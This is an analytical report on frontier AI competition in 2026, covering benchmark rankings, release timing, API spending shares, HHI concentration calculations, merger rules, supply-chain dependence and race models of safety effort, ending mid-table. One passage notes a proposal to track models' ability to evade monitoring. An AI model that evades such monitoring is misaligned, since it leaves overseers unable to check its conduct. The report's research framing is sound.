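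Counts by country are even more sensitive to definitions. In Epoch AI's data for 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 of 164 frontier models (48%) and American ones released 68 (41%). The total works out to about one model every two days, so Epoch's definition must include many models well below the best available. The count is good evidence that many Chinese organizations can train large models, but it is little help in judging how good the best ones are. In the October 2026 index, the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader.

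Even the release date can be ambiguous when a developer opens access in stages. Google opened Argon to selected users on September 30 and to everyone on October 13. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar staged release, first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Google went from Argon to Neon in 49 days by announcement date and 36 days by public release date, so keeping Argon restricted for longer would have made Google look faster by the second measure.

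### Google's four models in seven weeks

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, presumably after Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. That is an average of about 16 days between releases. A developer could keep up that pace because it was pulling ahead, catching up, or giving new names to small improvements.

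Google had released models quickly before, while trailing its competitors. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes a run of small, fast models that ended in early September. By then, Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship that chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised for June. In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch found Google's best models about 15 points behind the leaders. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI.

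The first Gemini 4 models brought much larger gains. Argon scored 12 points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 more than Google's last model above the Flash class, which was over seven months old, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, Carbon added another 9 points and took first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Neon added 1 point, but published scores can change that much without a new release. The scores of Carbon and Opus 5.5 both rose by a point between late October and mid-November.

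Neon's main advantages over Carbon are price and speed. It costs about 17% less per task at standard prices and takes about 21 minutes instead of 36. Neon uses about 15% more output tokens per task, so the saving comes entirely from Google's lower price per token, which Alphabet can afford whether or not Neon is cheaper to run. The speed is more likely to come from a technical improvement, though Google may also have given Neon more or better chips.

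Google therefore seems to have caught up in two large steps and then released a cheaper, faster model of about the same quality. This improves its position but is weak evidence of a lasting lead. Fable 5.2 passed Carbon within about two weeks, and Neon entered the ranking in third place. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had also entered in first place, as FutureSearch notes, before Google fell far behind.

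Carbon's first place was also worth less commercially than it appeared, because only selected users could buy the model. If Carbon took as long as Argon to reach the public, it became generally available around November 10, a day after Anthropic announced Fable 5.2. Neon ranked lower but was on sale to everyone from the start. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Neon's third place is therefore the better indicator of what Google could offer most customers.

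### Why rankings disagree

A model's rank depends on the choice of tests as well as on the model. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* counted three updates to the index in less than a week in September, and a larger revision followed in October. GPT-6 Astra was the same model throughout, but its position changed each time:

| Version of the index | GPT-6 Astra against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | Against Claude Fable 5.1 | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
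| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In use on September 3 | level | 5 points behind | Argon not yet out |
| September 4 | 4 points ahead | behind | Argon not yet out |
| September 7 | 6 points ahead | level | level |
| October 27 | not reported | at least 2 points ahead | 7 points ahead |

On launch day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model performed no better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol and cost 75% more per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* listed it eighth of 202 models in its class. Four days later it was tied for first. Under the October version of the ranking, GPT-6 Astra would have been alone in first place from September 3 until Opus 5.5 came out on September 22.

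The time a developer takes to match a rival's model also changes between versions. On the September 7 version, Google matched GPT-6 Astra after 27 days with Argon. On the October version, Argon fell well short, and Google took 55 days to match GPT-6 Astra, with Carbon.

An index is worth revising because models eventually solve nearly every problem in an old test, and because developers can tune a model to public tests. The October version puts 60% of its weight on tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 with that revision. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models more closely to the public tests, but harder tests can also spread scores out without any tuning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks developers understand how to raise a score much better than anyone understands how to design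 a meaningful test (*Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, 2026).

A single score also does not show what each model is good at. In the October results, six models each led at least one of the nine tests. Opus 5.5 was first overall, but a laboratory interested only in the two science tests would have chosen GPT-6 Astra.

The scores also depend on how much computation a model may use before it answers. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model, scored 36 at its highest setting. Headline rankings use the highest settings, while many customers presumably use lower ones to save money.

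Another ranking, from Epoch AI, put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. But on software engineering alone, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra trailed by 164 to 167. The two models were released within two days of each other, and either could be considered ahead, depending on the measure.

Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* also compares six models, using tasks that Epoch would otherwise give to its own employees. The results were graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the models met the full standard on any task.

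These tasks come from one research organization, whose graders have their own preferences, so the gap may be different in accounting or law. But many benchmarks measure only whether the final result is right, while employers also care whether the model found the important points and explained them clearly. A tie on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally useful at work.

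### How customers received GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, at token prices 20% lower. Early testers were generally much less impressed. Huxiu reports that the investor Matt Shumer found it almost unusable for really complex work, and that the software developer Theo Browne published a letter about why he hated it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on launch day that the company had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to work with. Forlini quotes a tester who preferred Opus 5.5 for coding but praised the new model's ability to operate a computer as "nuts".

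Huxiu also compares the two models' sales. The article's summary gives GPT-6.2 a 5.9% share of API spending, against 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. But the original data are estimates by the tracking site 06.ai and cover only spending through the routing service OpenRouter. The 5.9% is GPT-6.2 Astra's share in the week to December 3.

OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter's annualized revenue was $140 million in July. If that all came from a 5% commission, customers would have been spending about $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter, less than 3% of the $105 billion combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. Its customers probably also react to a release faster than a large company with one main supplier would.

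Lower prices explain some of the fall from 23.9% to 5.9%. If customers had used the same amount of GPT-6.2 Astra at GPT-6 Astra's prices, its share would have been about 7%. The largest discount was on cached input, which is text the model has already processed. Its price fell from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Even if all spending on GPT-6.2 Astra had been on cached input, the adjusted share would be below 14%.

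Some customers may also have chosen GPT-6.2 Sol, which matches GPT-6 Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI would keep those customers but earn less from them.

The two models also faced different rivals. The comparison is at 16 days after launch, which for GPT-6 Astra was September 19, three days before Opus 5.5 came out. Opus 5.5 reached 33.4% of OpenRouter spending in its fourth week. GPT-6.2 Astra competed from its first day with Opus 5.5 and with Fable 5.2, which has the same token prices, and Neon came out a day later. The fall is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra attracted less demand than GPT-6 Astra had, but it would probably have been smaller if GPT-6.2 Astra had faced the same rivals as GPT-6 Astra.

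The index was a poor guide to sales in both cases. It initially showed no gain for GPT-6 Astra over its predecessor, yet PlayGround.ru's *GPT-6 Astra помогла OpenAI впервые за 2,5 года обойти Anthropic* reports that the model put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in OpenRouter spending for the first time in about two and a half years. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points but sold poorly. Artificial Analysis's separate coding index tracked sales somewhat better. GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on it for about the same cost, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra. This would make sense if coding accounts for much of the spending, but two releases are too few to establish a pattern.

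Effects on total revenue are harder to find. OpenAI's run rate rose from about $29 billion to $40 billion between the start of July and August, before GPT-6 Astra came out. The run rate stopped growing around the end of September, seven weeks before GPT-6.2 came out. GPT-6.2 therefore cannot have caused the October slowdown, though it may have failed to restart growth.

### Models outsiders cannot see

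Rankings cover only models that developers let outsiders test, so they leave out stronger internal models. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

Suppose developers A and B finish equally good models in January. A starts selling its model in February, while B uses its own only internally until July. A ranking published in May would show B behind A, even though B has had equally good technology since January and may have used it to develop something better. Developer C, which has had trouble with training and finishes nothing until July, would look the same as B. Outsiders also could not tell whether B was holding its model back because it was dangerous, because it cost too much to serve or because it was more valuable inside the company.

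Internal use is already substantial at OpenAI. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents would have cost $2,400 a day at public API prices, 62% more than in September, according to company figures relayed by Huxiu. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day. OpenAI can't sell customers the computing power its researchers use, so a company could release less and earn less for a while to develop its next model faster.

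Frequent releases can also hide a pause in development. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol both came out during the halt, so anyone counting releases would have concluded that OpenAI was speeding up. If the halt delayed a later model, the gap would appear in the release record only months afterward, and the record would not show what caused it.

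Hidden progress also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyze two firms that can each race or keep pace with improvements in safety. In one version of their model, a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and risky only when it deploys the result. Suppose safety improves half as fast as a firm can develop AI at full speed. If one firm secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety, a two-month delay before deployment gives it a lead of one month's full-speed progress, and a six-month delay gives it a lead of three months' progress. A longer delay therefore increases what a firm can gain by breaking an understanding to go slowly. The temptation may be greater in practice, because a real developer can use a model for research before deploying it.

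Developers have started to release some information about internal progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss on November 22, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan followed on December 4 with a record going back to the first Claude. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Huxiu describes the two publications as an attempt to find a common measure for limiting the speed of AI development. Kaplan also proposed tracking models' general abilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up its own development. Each company's loss curve can show whether it is speeding up, but because loss depends on the text being predicted, the curves can show which company is ahead only if both use the same text.

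## How concentrated the market is

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each led or shared the lead in a major ranking during the autumn of 2026, but these rankings don't measure how concentrated the market is. Published estimates of concentration range from the equivalent of two and a half equal-sized developers to twenty, mostly because they measure different things.

### Calculating concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

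HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one firm's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add only 400 between them.

The index is easier to picture when converted to the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 10,000 divided by the index. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Their score is 2,600, equivalent to about 3.8 equal-sized firms.

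Here is the calculation for Menlo Ventures' estimates of what businesses spend on API access:

| | Share, 2025 | Squared | Share, September 2026 | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| All others | 12% | 0 to 144 | 5% | 0 to 25 |
| HHI | | 2,770 to 2,914 | | 4,067 to 4,092 |
| Equal-sized firms | | 3.4 to 3.6 | | 2.4 to 2.5 |

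The result is a range because Menlo groups the smaller companies together as "all others." If that group is many tiny firms, their squared shares add almost nothing. If it is a single firm, it adds 144 points in 2025 and 25 in 2026. Either way, the market went from being as concentrated as one with about 3.5 equal firms to one with about 2.5. Anthropic's squared share rose by 1,425 points, more than the total increase, while OpenAI's rose by 232 and Google's fell by 360.

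Menlo's market share estimates come from a survey of fewer than 400 people, and squaring the shares to calculate the index magnifies errors for the largest firms. But even if Menlo overstated Anthropic's 2026 share by five points and understated OpenAI's by the same amount, the index would still be about 3,880, far above its 2025 level. Ramp's sample of token spending in late October gives a higher value, about 4,900.

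A simpler measure is the combined share of the largest three or four firms, known as a concentration ratio. The top three firms in Menlo's data had 88% of spending in 2025 and 95% in 2026. Menlo does not list the fourth company's share separately, so a four-firm ratio can't be calculated from its data. A concentration ratio does not reflect how the leaders divide their part of the market. Three firms with about 32% each have almost the same ratio as three with 85%, 5% and 5%, but the HHI is about 3,000 for the first group and about 7,300 for the second. In Ramp's data, Anthropic and OpenAI together took 95.5% of token spending in late September and 95.6% four weeks later, yet the HHI rose by about 300 points because Anthropic's lead had grown.

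### Why published figures differ

Two economists have published values that differ greatly from those above. Akimitsu puts the index at about 490 by one measure and 1,149 by another. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026.

| Market and measure | Date | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier models released, by developer (Akimitsu) | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
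| Use on OpenRouter, by developer (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Paid access to language models (Du) | Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Paid access to language models (Du) | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Business API spending (from Menlo's shares) | 2025 | 2,770 to 2,914 | about 3.5 |
| Business API spending (from Menlo's shares) | September 2026 | 4,067 to 4,092 | about 2.5 |

Akimitsu's lowest value, 490, comes from counting every release equally. A model that nobody pays for adds as much to its developer's share as one that brings in billions of dollars, so the value shows little about how revenue is divided among developers.

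The second value is based on shares of activity on OpenRouter, a routing service popular with cost-conscious software developers. Akimitsu leaves the combined share of the smallest suppliers unsquared, so 1,149 is a minimum. The true value could not have exceeded about 1,640, because the largest supplier had 19% and no other reached 16%.

Measuring market shares by use instead of spending makes a large difference to the HHI, even when the customers are identical. Suppose two closed developers each handle 20% of tokens and five open-weight developers each handle 12%. The HHI by tokens is 1,520. At Menlo's average prices of $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones, each closed developer receives 39% of the money and each open one about 4%, so the HHI by spending is about 3,150.

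Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own models, calculates the HHI separately for each type of use on OpenRouter. A few commercial suppliers dominate some uses, including programming, translation, and legal and health questions. Combining uses into one market can hide this. Suppose A and B are the only suppliers in two markets of equal size, and A has 80% of programming while B has 80% of translation. Each market has an HHI of 6,800, but the combined market is split evenly and has an HHI of 5,000. The lower figure understates concentration for a company that needs a programming model, because B's strength in translation doesn't help it.

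The market for open-weight models alone does not look fragmented either. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports an HHI of 0.202 for requests on one hosting service. This is 2,020 on the usual scale, equivalent to about five model families with equal shares. The calculation leaves out less frequently used families, which enlarges every remaining share, so the HHI for all requests would be somewhat lower.

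*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates market shares from the number of business relationships each company has rather than from sales, and expects that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

Grouping developers by country changes the result again. Akimitsu's index of model releases by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because American and Chinese organizations released nearly all the models. But the 2026 value is based on only 23 releases through July. It is consistent with three countries releasing 16, 6 and 1 models, and moving two models from the first country to the second would lower it by about 600 points. The comparison still shows why a government worried about dependence on foreign AI might consider the market concentrated even when customers can choose among many companies.

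### Did concentration rise or fall?

Du's market share figures are hard to check. The paper uses list prices for 318 models from OpenRouter, technical records for 3,237 models from Epoch AI, and 62 historical prices. None of these sources shows how much anyone bought. Du acknowledges this and calls the market shares "proxy-based", but never names the proxy.

Du's results do not look like shares of spending. They show OpenAI falling from 65% to 34% while DeepSeek rises from zero to 13% within 18 months. If those were shares of revenue, DeepSeek's revenue would have been more than a third of OpenAI's. But Menlo's previous survey found that Chinese open models together accounted for only about 1% of businesses' API use in late 2025. Du may have measured something closer to general usage or attention, and the exact values deserve little weight.

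The direction of Du's trend is more believable, at least for the early years. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products had 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, had 30%. Google had 7% (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*). These shares give an HHI of at least 2,470 if OpenAI and Microsoft are counted as separate sellers, and at least 4,810, close to Du's starting point, if they are counted as one source of models.

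The fall in Du's index and the rise in Menlo's data also happened in mostly different years. More than 90% of the fall had occurred by early 2025, when the index stood at 2,290. The rise in Menlo's data, which cover business spending, came later, between 2025 and September 2026. Concentration plausibly fell as rivals caught up with OpenAI, then rose again as Anthropic pulled ahead in business sales. This account is rough because it combines series that measure different markets. But Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is therefore less urgent, and the series behind that conclusion ends before most of Anthropic's rise.

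### The merger thresholds

American competition authorities use the HHI mainly to decide which mergers to challenge. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it meets either of two tests:

| Test | Level after the merger | Increase in HHI caused by the merger |
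| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration of the market | HHI above 1,800 | More than 100 |
| Size of the merged firm | Share above 30% | More than 100 |

The companies can rebut the presumption with other evidence, but they need stronger evidence the further the numbers exceed the thresholds.

A merger of firms with percentage shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, because their combined contribution goes from a² + b² to (a + b)². With Menlo's 2026 market shares, a merger of OpenAI and Google would add 2 × 31 × 9 = 558 points. Anthropic, with 55%, would exceed the 100-point limit by buying any rival with more than about 0.9% of the market.

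The 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market dates from 1982. The agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010, when the U.S. Department of Justice treated markets between 1,500 and 2,500 as moderately concentrated, and lowered it back to 1,800 in 2023. Du uses the 2010 scale and therefore describes the market as moving from highly to moderately concentrated. On the 2023 scale, the market remained highly concentrated, because all five of Du's values, including the last one of 2,086, are above 1,800.

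The figures for this industry fall into every category on the current scale. Akimitsu's 490 is low, the figure of 1,149 is moderate, and the values for Menlo's market are more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. An agency challenging a merger would have to defend its choice of market in court. Menlo's market definition is only a starting point, since it excludes subscriptions, which some businesses could use instead of an API.

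These presumptions also apply only to mergers. Anthropic reached 55% by winning customers, and no threshold in the guidelines makes that unlawful. Large companies have found ways to absorb smaller developers without buying them. Korinek and Vipra describe how Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024 in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Such deals can remove an independent competitor even though the company still legally exists.

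### Prices and market power

A concentrated market can still be competitive. Suppose two companies sell identical models, and each spends $4 to serve a customer. If one charges $10, the other can charge $9 and take every customer. The first then drops to $8, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is just above $4. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Neither company has any power over its price, even though the HHI is 5,000.

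In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra judged the best models to be close substitutes. In blind comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's top model to Google's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, however, suggest that it has some market power. The company took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Cloud partners kept another 6% to 10% of revenue, according to the anonymous estimate that Axios reported. That leaves roughly 75% to 79% of revenue after the direct cost of sales, where Bertrand competition would leave almost nothing. Anthropic can apparently charge far more than it costs to serve a customer and still grow quickly.

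Anthropic spent about four times as much on research and development as on serving customers, so a price above the cost of serving them is not a sign of excessive profit. When most of a product's cost comes before the first sale, any company that charges only the cost of serving customers eventually goes bankrupt.

Falling token prices are the most common evidence against market power. Du calculates a 600-fold decline, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Kharazian found that the average price Ramp's customers paid fell by 21% in one month in the autumn of 2026.

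The average price of tokens can fall without any company cutting its prices. If customers buy half of their tokens at $10 per million and half at $1, the average is $5.50. If they instead buy 40% at $10 and 60% at $1, it falls to $4.60, a 16% drop. Some of the autumn decline certainly came from lower prices, since OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra below GPT-6 Astra, but part of it may have come from businesses moving routine work to cheaper models.

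A company's profit margin can rise even after a real price cut. If the company lowers its price from $10 to $5 while its cost falls from $5 to $1, its margin rises from 50% to 80%. Du attributes practically all of the decline in costs to better software and model design. But this estimate is what remains after accounting for hardware, and Du has data on prices, not developers' costs, so it may also include shrinking profit margins.

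Du estimates that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.5 years for mid-priced ones. Flagship prices showed hardly any steady trend, and time explained only 3% of their variation. Du suggests that developers can charge a premium for new abilities until a rival matches them. For example, DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 at $0.55 per million tokens, when OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15.

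This comparison between classes is flawed because Du sorts models partly by price. Du's flagship group starts at $5 per million input tokens, so a top model priced below that can drop out of it. Claude Opus 5.5, at $4, would count as mid-priced even though it ranked first when it came out. Customers have probably gained more from price cuts on top models than Du's flagship trend suggests.

A developer can use market power without raising prices. Besanson analyzes a developer that sells access to its model and also competes with some of its customers, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude to coding companies while offering Claude Code. The developer could give those customers slower service, shorter context limits or no access to its best model. It would gain users for its own product but lose API revenue if the customers moved to another supplier. In Besanson's model, the incentive to do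 this grows with the profit on the developer's own product and shrinks when API prices are high or customers can leave easily.

Besanson's ratings of actual companies rest partly on judgment. Besanson's model also has only one supplier, so it probably overstates the danger in a market where many customers already use two. The analysis is still useful because it identifies what to look for, such as a developer treating its rivals worse even while its prices fall and its market share stays the same. Limited access to a top AI model is ambiguous evidence of such treatment, since a developer may also restrict a model because it is dangerous.

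### Entry and economies of scale

If new companies can enter easily, even a dominant developer has to keep its prices low. Elon Musk founded xAI, the company behind Grok, in March 2023, and within 17 months Grok-2 ranked third among developers' best models. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is gaining customers quickly, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that will push down Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. Amazon's Ergo, released in December, also puts pressure on prices because anyone can download it and offer it for sale.

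Both entrants belong to very large companies, so their entry is little evidence that a start-up could do the same. Little spending has moved to them so far. SpaceX had only about 2% of token spending in Ramp's sample, and Ergo is too new to have a sales record.

Economies of scale are the reason to expect few developers to survive. Training a model costs the same however many customers use it, so a larger developer can spread that cost over more sales. One model can also do many different jobs, which gives a large developer a further advantage over a specialist.

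The number of developers a market can support depends on how quickly the fixed cost of staying at the frontier grows compared with sales. Suppose that cost is $10 billion a year for each developer, and customers together pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. Six equal developers can break even. If the fixed cost triples to $30 billion while the surplus from customers doubles to $120 billion, only four can break even.

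Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether training costs or the market would grow faster. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier training had grown about threefold a year. The combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. If training costs had stayed on their old trend, the market would have gained room for more developers. Development spending probably sped up too, so this comparison is not conclusive. But it suggests that the recent rise in concentration came more from customers' preference for Anthropic's models than from the market being too small for other developers.

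A small company may be able to train a good model for a modest sum and still be unable to sell it on the scale of Anthropic or OpenAI. Du puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million, against $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is another reason to doubt that only the largest companies can compete. But such estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out the failed experiments that led to it, as Korinek and Vipra point out. They also omit the cost of the computers needed to serve customers.

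Markets for social networks and other digital platforms often began with many competitors and ended with one or two. Economists call this tipping. Korinek and Vipra see some of the same forces in AI, including economies of scale and customers' reluctance to switch. Network effects are weaker, because a person gains little when someone else joins ChatGPT. Data from users helps a developer improve its models, but if each additional batch helps less than the last, a smaller rival can catch up.

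A developer with a better AI model can use it to build the next one faster, an advantage that ordinary platforms lack. Whether this locks in a leader depends on how quickly further progress becomes harder. The lead among public models changed often in 2026, which suggests that rivals can still catch up.

### Shared owners and suppliers

An HHI based on each company's market share treats developers as fully independent, so it leaves out the stakes that large technology companies hold in them. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft, which had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, bought Anthropic shares in 2026.

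Owning a stake in a rival can weaken a company's incentive to compete with it. Suppose Google owned 10% of Anthropic (an invented figure) and won over an Anthropic customer worth $100 in profit to either company. Google would gain $100 but lose $10 through its stake, leaving it $90 better off. It would still have reason to compete for the customer, but slightly less than a company with no stake, which would gain the full $100.

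Counting Anthropic (55%) and Google (9%) as one firm in Menlo's 2026 market would raise the HHI by 990 points, to about 5,060. That is an upper limit on the effect of Google's minority stake in Anthropic. The effect is probably much smaller, especially if the shares carry no votes.

Investors can also favor one developer over another. In October 2024, OpenAI asked investors in its funding round, including Nvidia, not to back its rivals, which could have made it harder for those rivals to raise money. The arrangement evidently did not last, since Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic in 2026. A chip supplier with stakes in both companies has less reason to withhold chips from either, though it may also have less interest in seeing them cut prices.

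Concentration is much higher among the companies that make AI hardware. Akimitsu compares the steps of the supply chain on the same scale:

| Step | Leading firms | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud computing | Top three, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
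| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI processor. Advanced packaging joins the two into a working unit, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints the finest patterns on the chips. Akimitsu also reports that one firm supplies about 86% of AI processors. That share alone implies an HHI of nearly 7,400.

A dominant supplier could raise its price, but for some inputs the greater danger is losing the supply altogether. If an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price makes the chip only about 1% more expensive, but without the input nobody can make the chip. Akimitsu's clearest example is gallium, a metal that accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost. China produces 99% of the basic grade, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States.

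A shortage at one of these steps might leave the developers' market shares unchanged, because it would limit all of them at once. It could also determine which of them grows, if a supplier has to choose whose orders to fill first. Google designs its own processors, but that only removes its dependence on another company's design.

Competition authorities can do little about most of this, because a US merger review cannot create a second maker of lithography machines or a gallium refinery outside China. Akimitsu argues that governments would have to use export controls and subsidies instead.

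### What the competition authorities have found

British and American authorities began examining the AI industry in 2023. The findings that Korinek and Vipra summarize are mostly warnings about what could happen, not rulings that a developer had broken the law.

The FTC pointed out in June 2023 that a few companies controlled much of the data, talent and computing power needed to build models. In January 2024 it opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting study, published in 2025, examined how such deals affect access to computing power and other inputs, according to Akimitsu.

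Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles for the market in September 2023, including fair access to data and computing power. In 2024 it identified three main risks: companies that control essential inputs could restrict access to them, companies that already dominate consumer or business markets could distort competition in AI, and partnerships among the largest companies could extend their dominance. The British and American authorities and the European Commission repeated much of this in a joint statement in July 2024.

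These concerns fit the evidence on shared owners and suppliers better than the evidence on developers' market shares. The authorities worried more about who controlled what developers needed than about how many companies sold models.

Possible remedies have drawbacks. Korinek and Vipra suggest common API standards, which would make it easier for customers to switch. Xu and colleagues find that forcing developers to disclose more about their models can backfire. A low introductory price is profitable only if the customer stays, so if full disclosure makes a rival's model too easy to adopt, the established developer charges more from the start.

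After the change of administration in the United States, the FTC's chair, Ferguson (2025), told the agency's staff in *Merger Guidelines* that the 2023 merger guidelines remained in effect, but the agencies can still change how strictly they apply them. In July 2026 the Justice Department introduced a faster form of merger review, which lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* saw as friendlier to business than the previous administration's approach.

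The FTC has also lost some of its independence. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reported in September 2026 that a Supreme Court decision had left the agency as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department. Neither change was specific to AI, but both make the response to a merger between frontier developers more likely to depend on the president's priorities as well as on the HHI.

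## Whether closer competition reduces safety effort

Competition authorities worry about markets with too few companies, but many AI safety researchers worry that developers racing each other will cut testing to stay ahead. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models of what self-interested companies would do under stated assumptions. In most of these models, two rivals are more reckless than a single developer. Results differ on the effect of a third or fourth rival, and on whether it helps if rivals can see each other's progress.

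### The basic race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, but every team suffers the disaster.

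A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team does not care who wins. For companies, e is roughly the size of the prize for being first, because the more the winner takes, the less is left for the others.

Suppose that companies A and B compete with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and that neither knows how capable either of them is. These are their expected payoffs if each chooses between complete safety and a small cut:

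| | B chooses s = 1 | B chooses s = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chooses s = 1 | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.44, B 0.51 |
| A chooses s = 0.9 | A 0.51, B 0.44 | A 0.45, B 0.45 |

If companies A and B are both completely safe, each wins half the time and has a payoff of 0.5. If A cuts its safety level to 0.9, it wins about 56% of the time, and its payoff (its chance of winning times its safety level) rises to about 0.51. B then does better by cutting to 0.9 too, which leaves both with 0.45. For the same reason, both keep cutting until their safety levels reach 0.75. At that point, another cut of 0.1 would lower a company's payoff from 0.375 to 0.367, and neither company gains by changing its level alone. This equilibrium has a 25% chance of disaster, although both companies would prefer that both be completely safe.

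If n teams know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en, where µ is how much skill matters and e is the size of the prize. The chance of disaster rises with the number of teams and the size of the prize. It falls as skill matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

Risk also depends on what the teams know:

| Chance of disaster at µ = 1.5 | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
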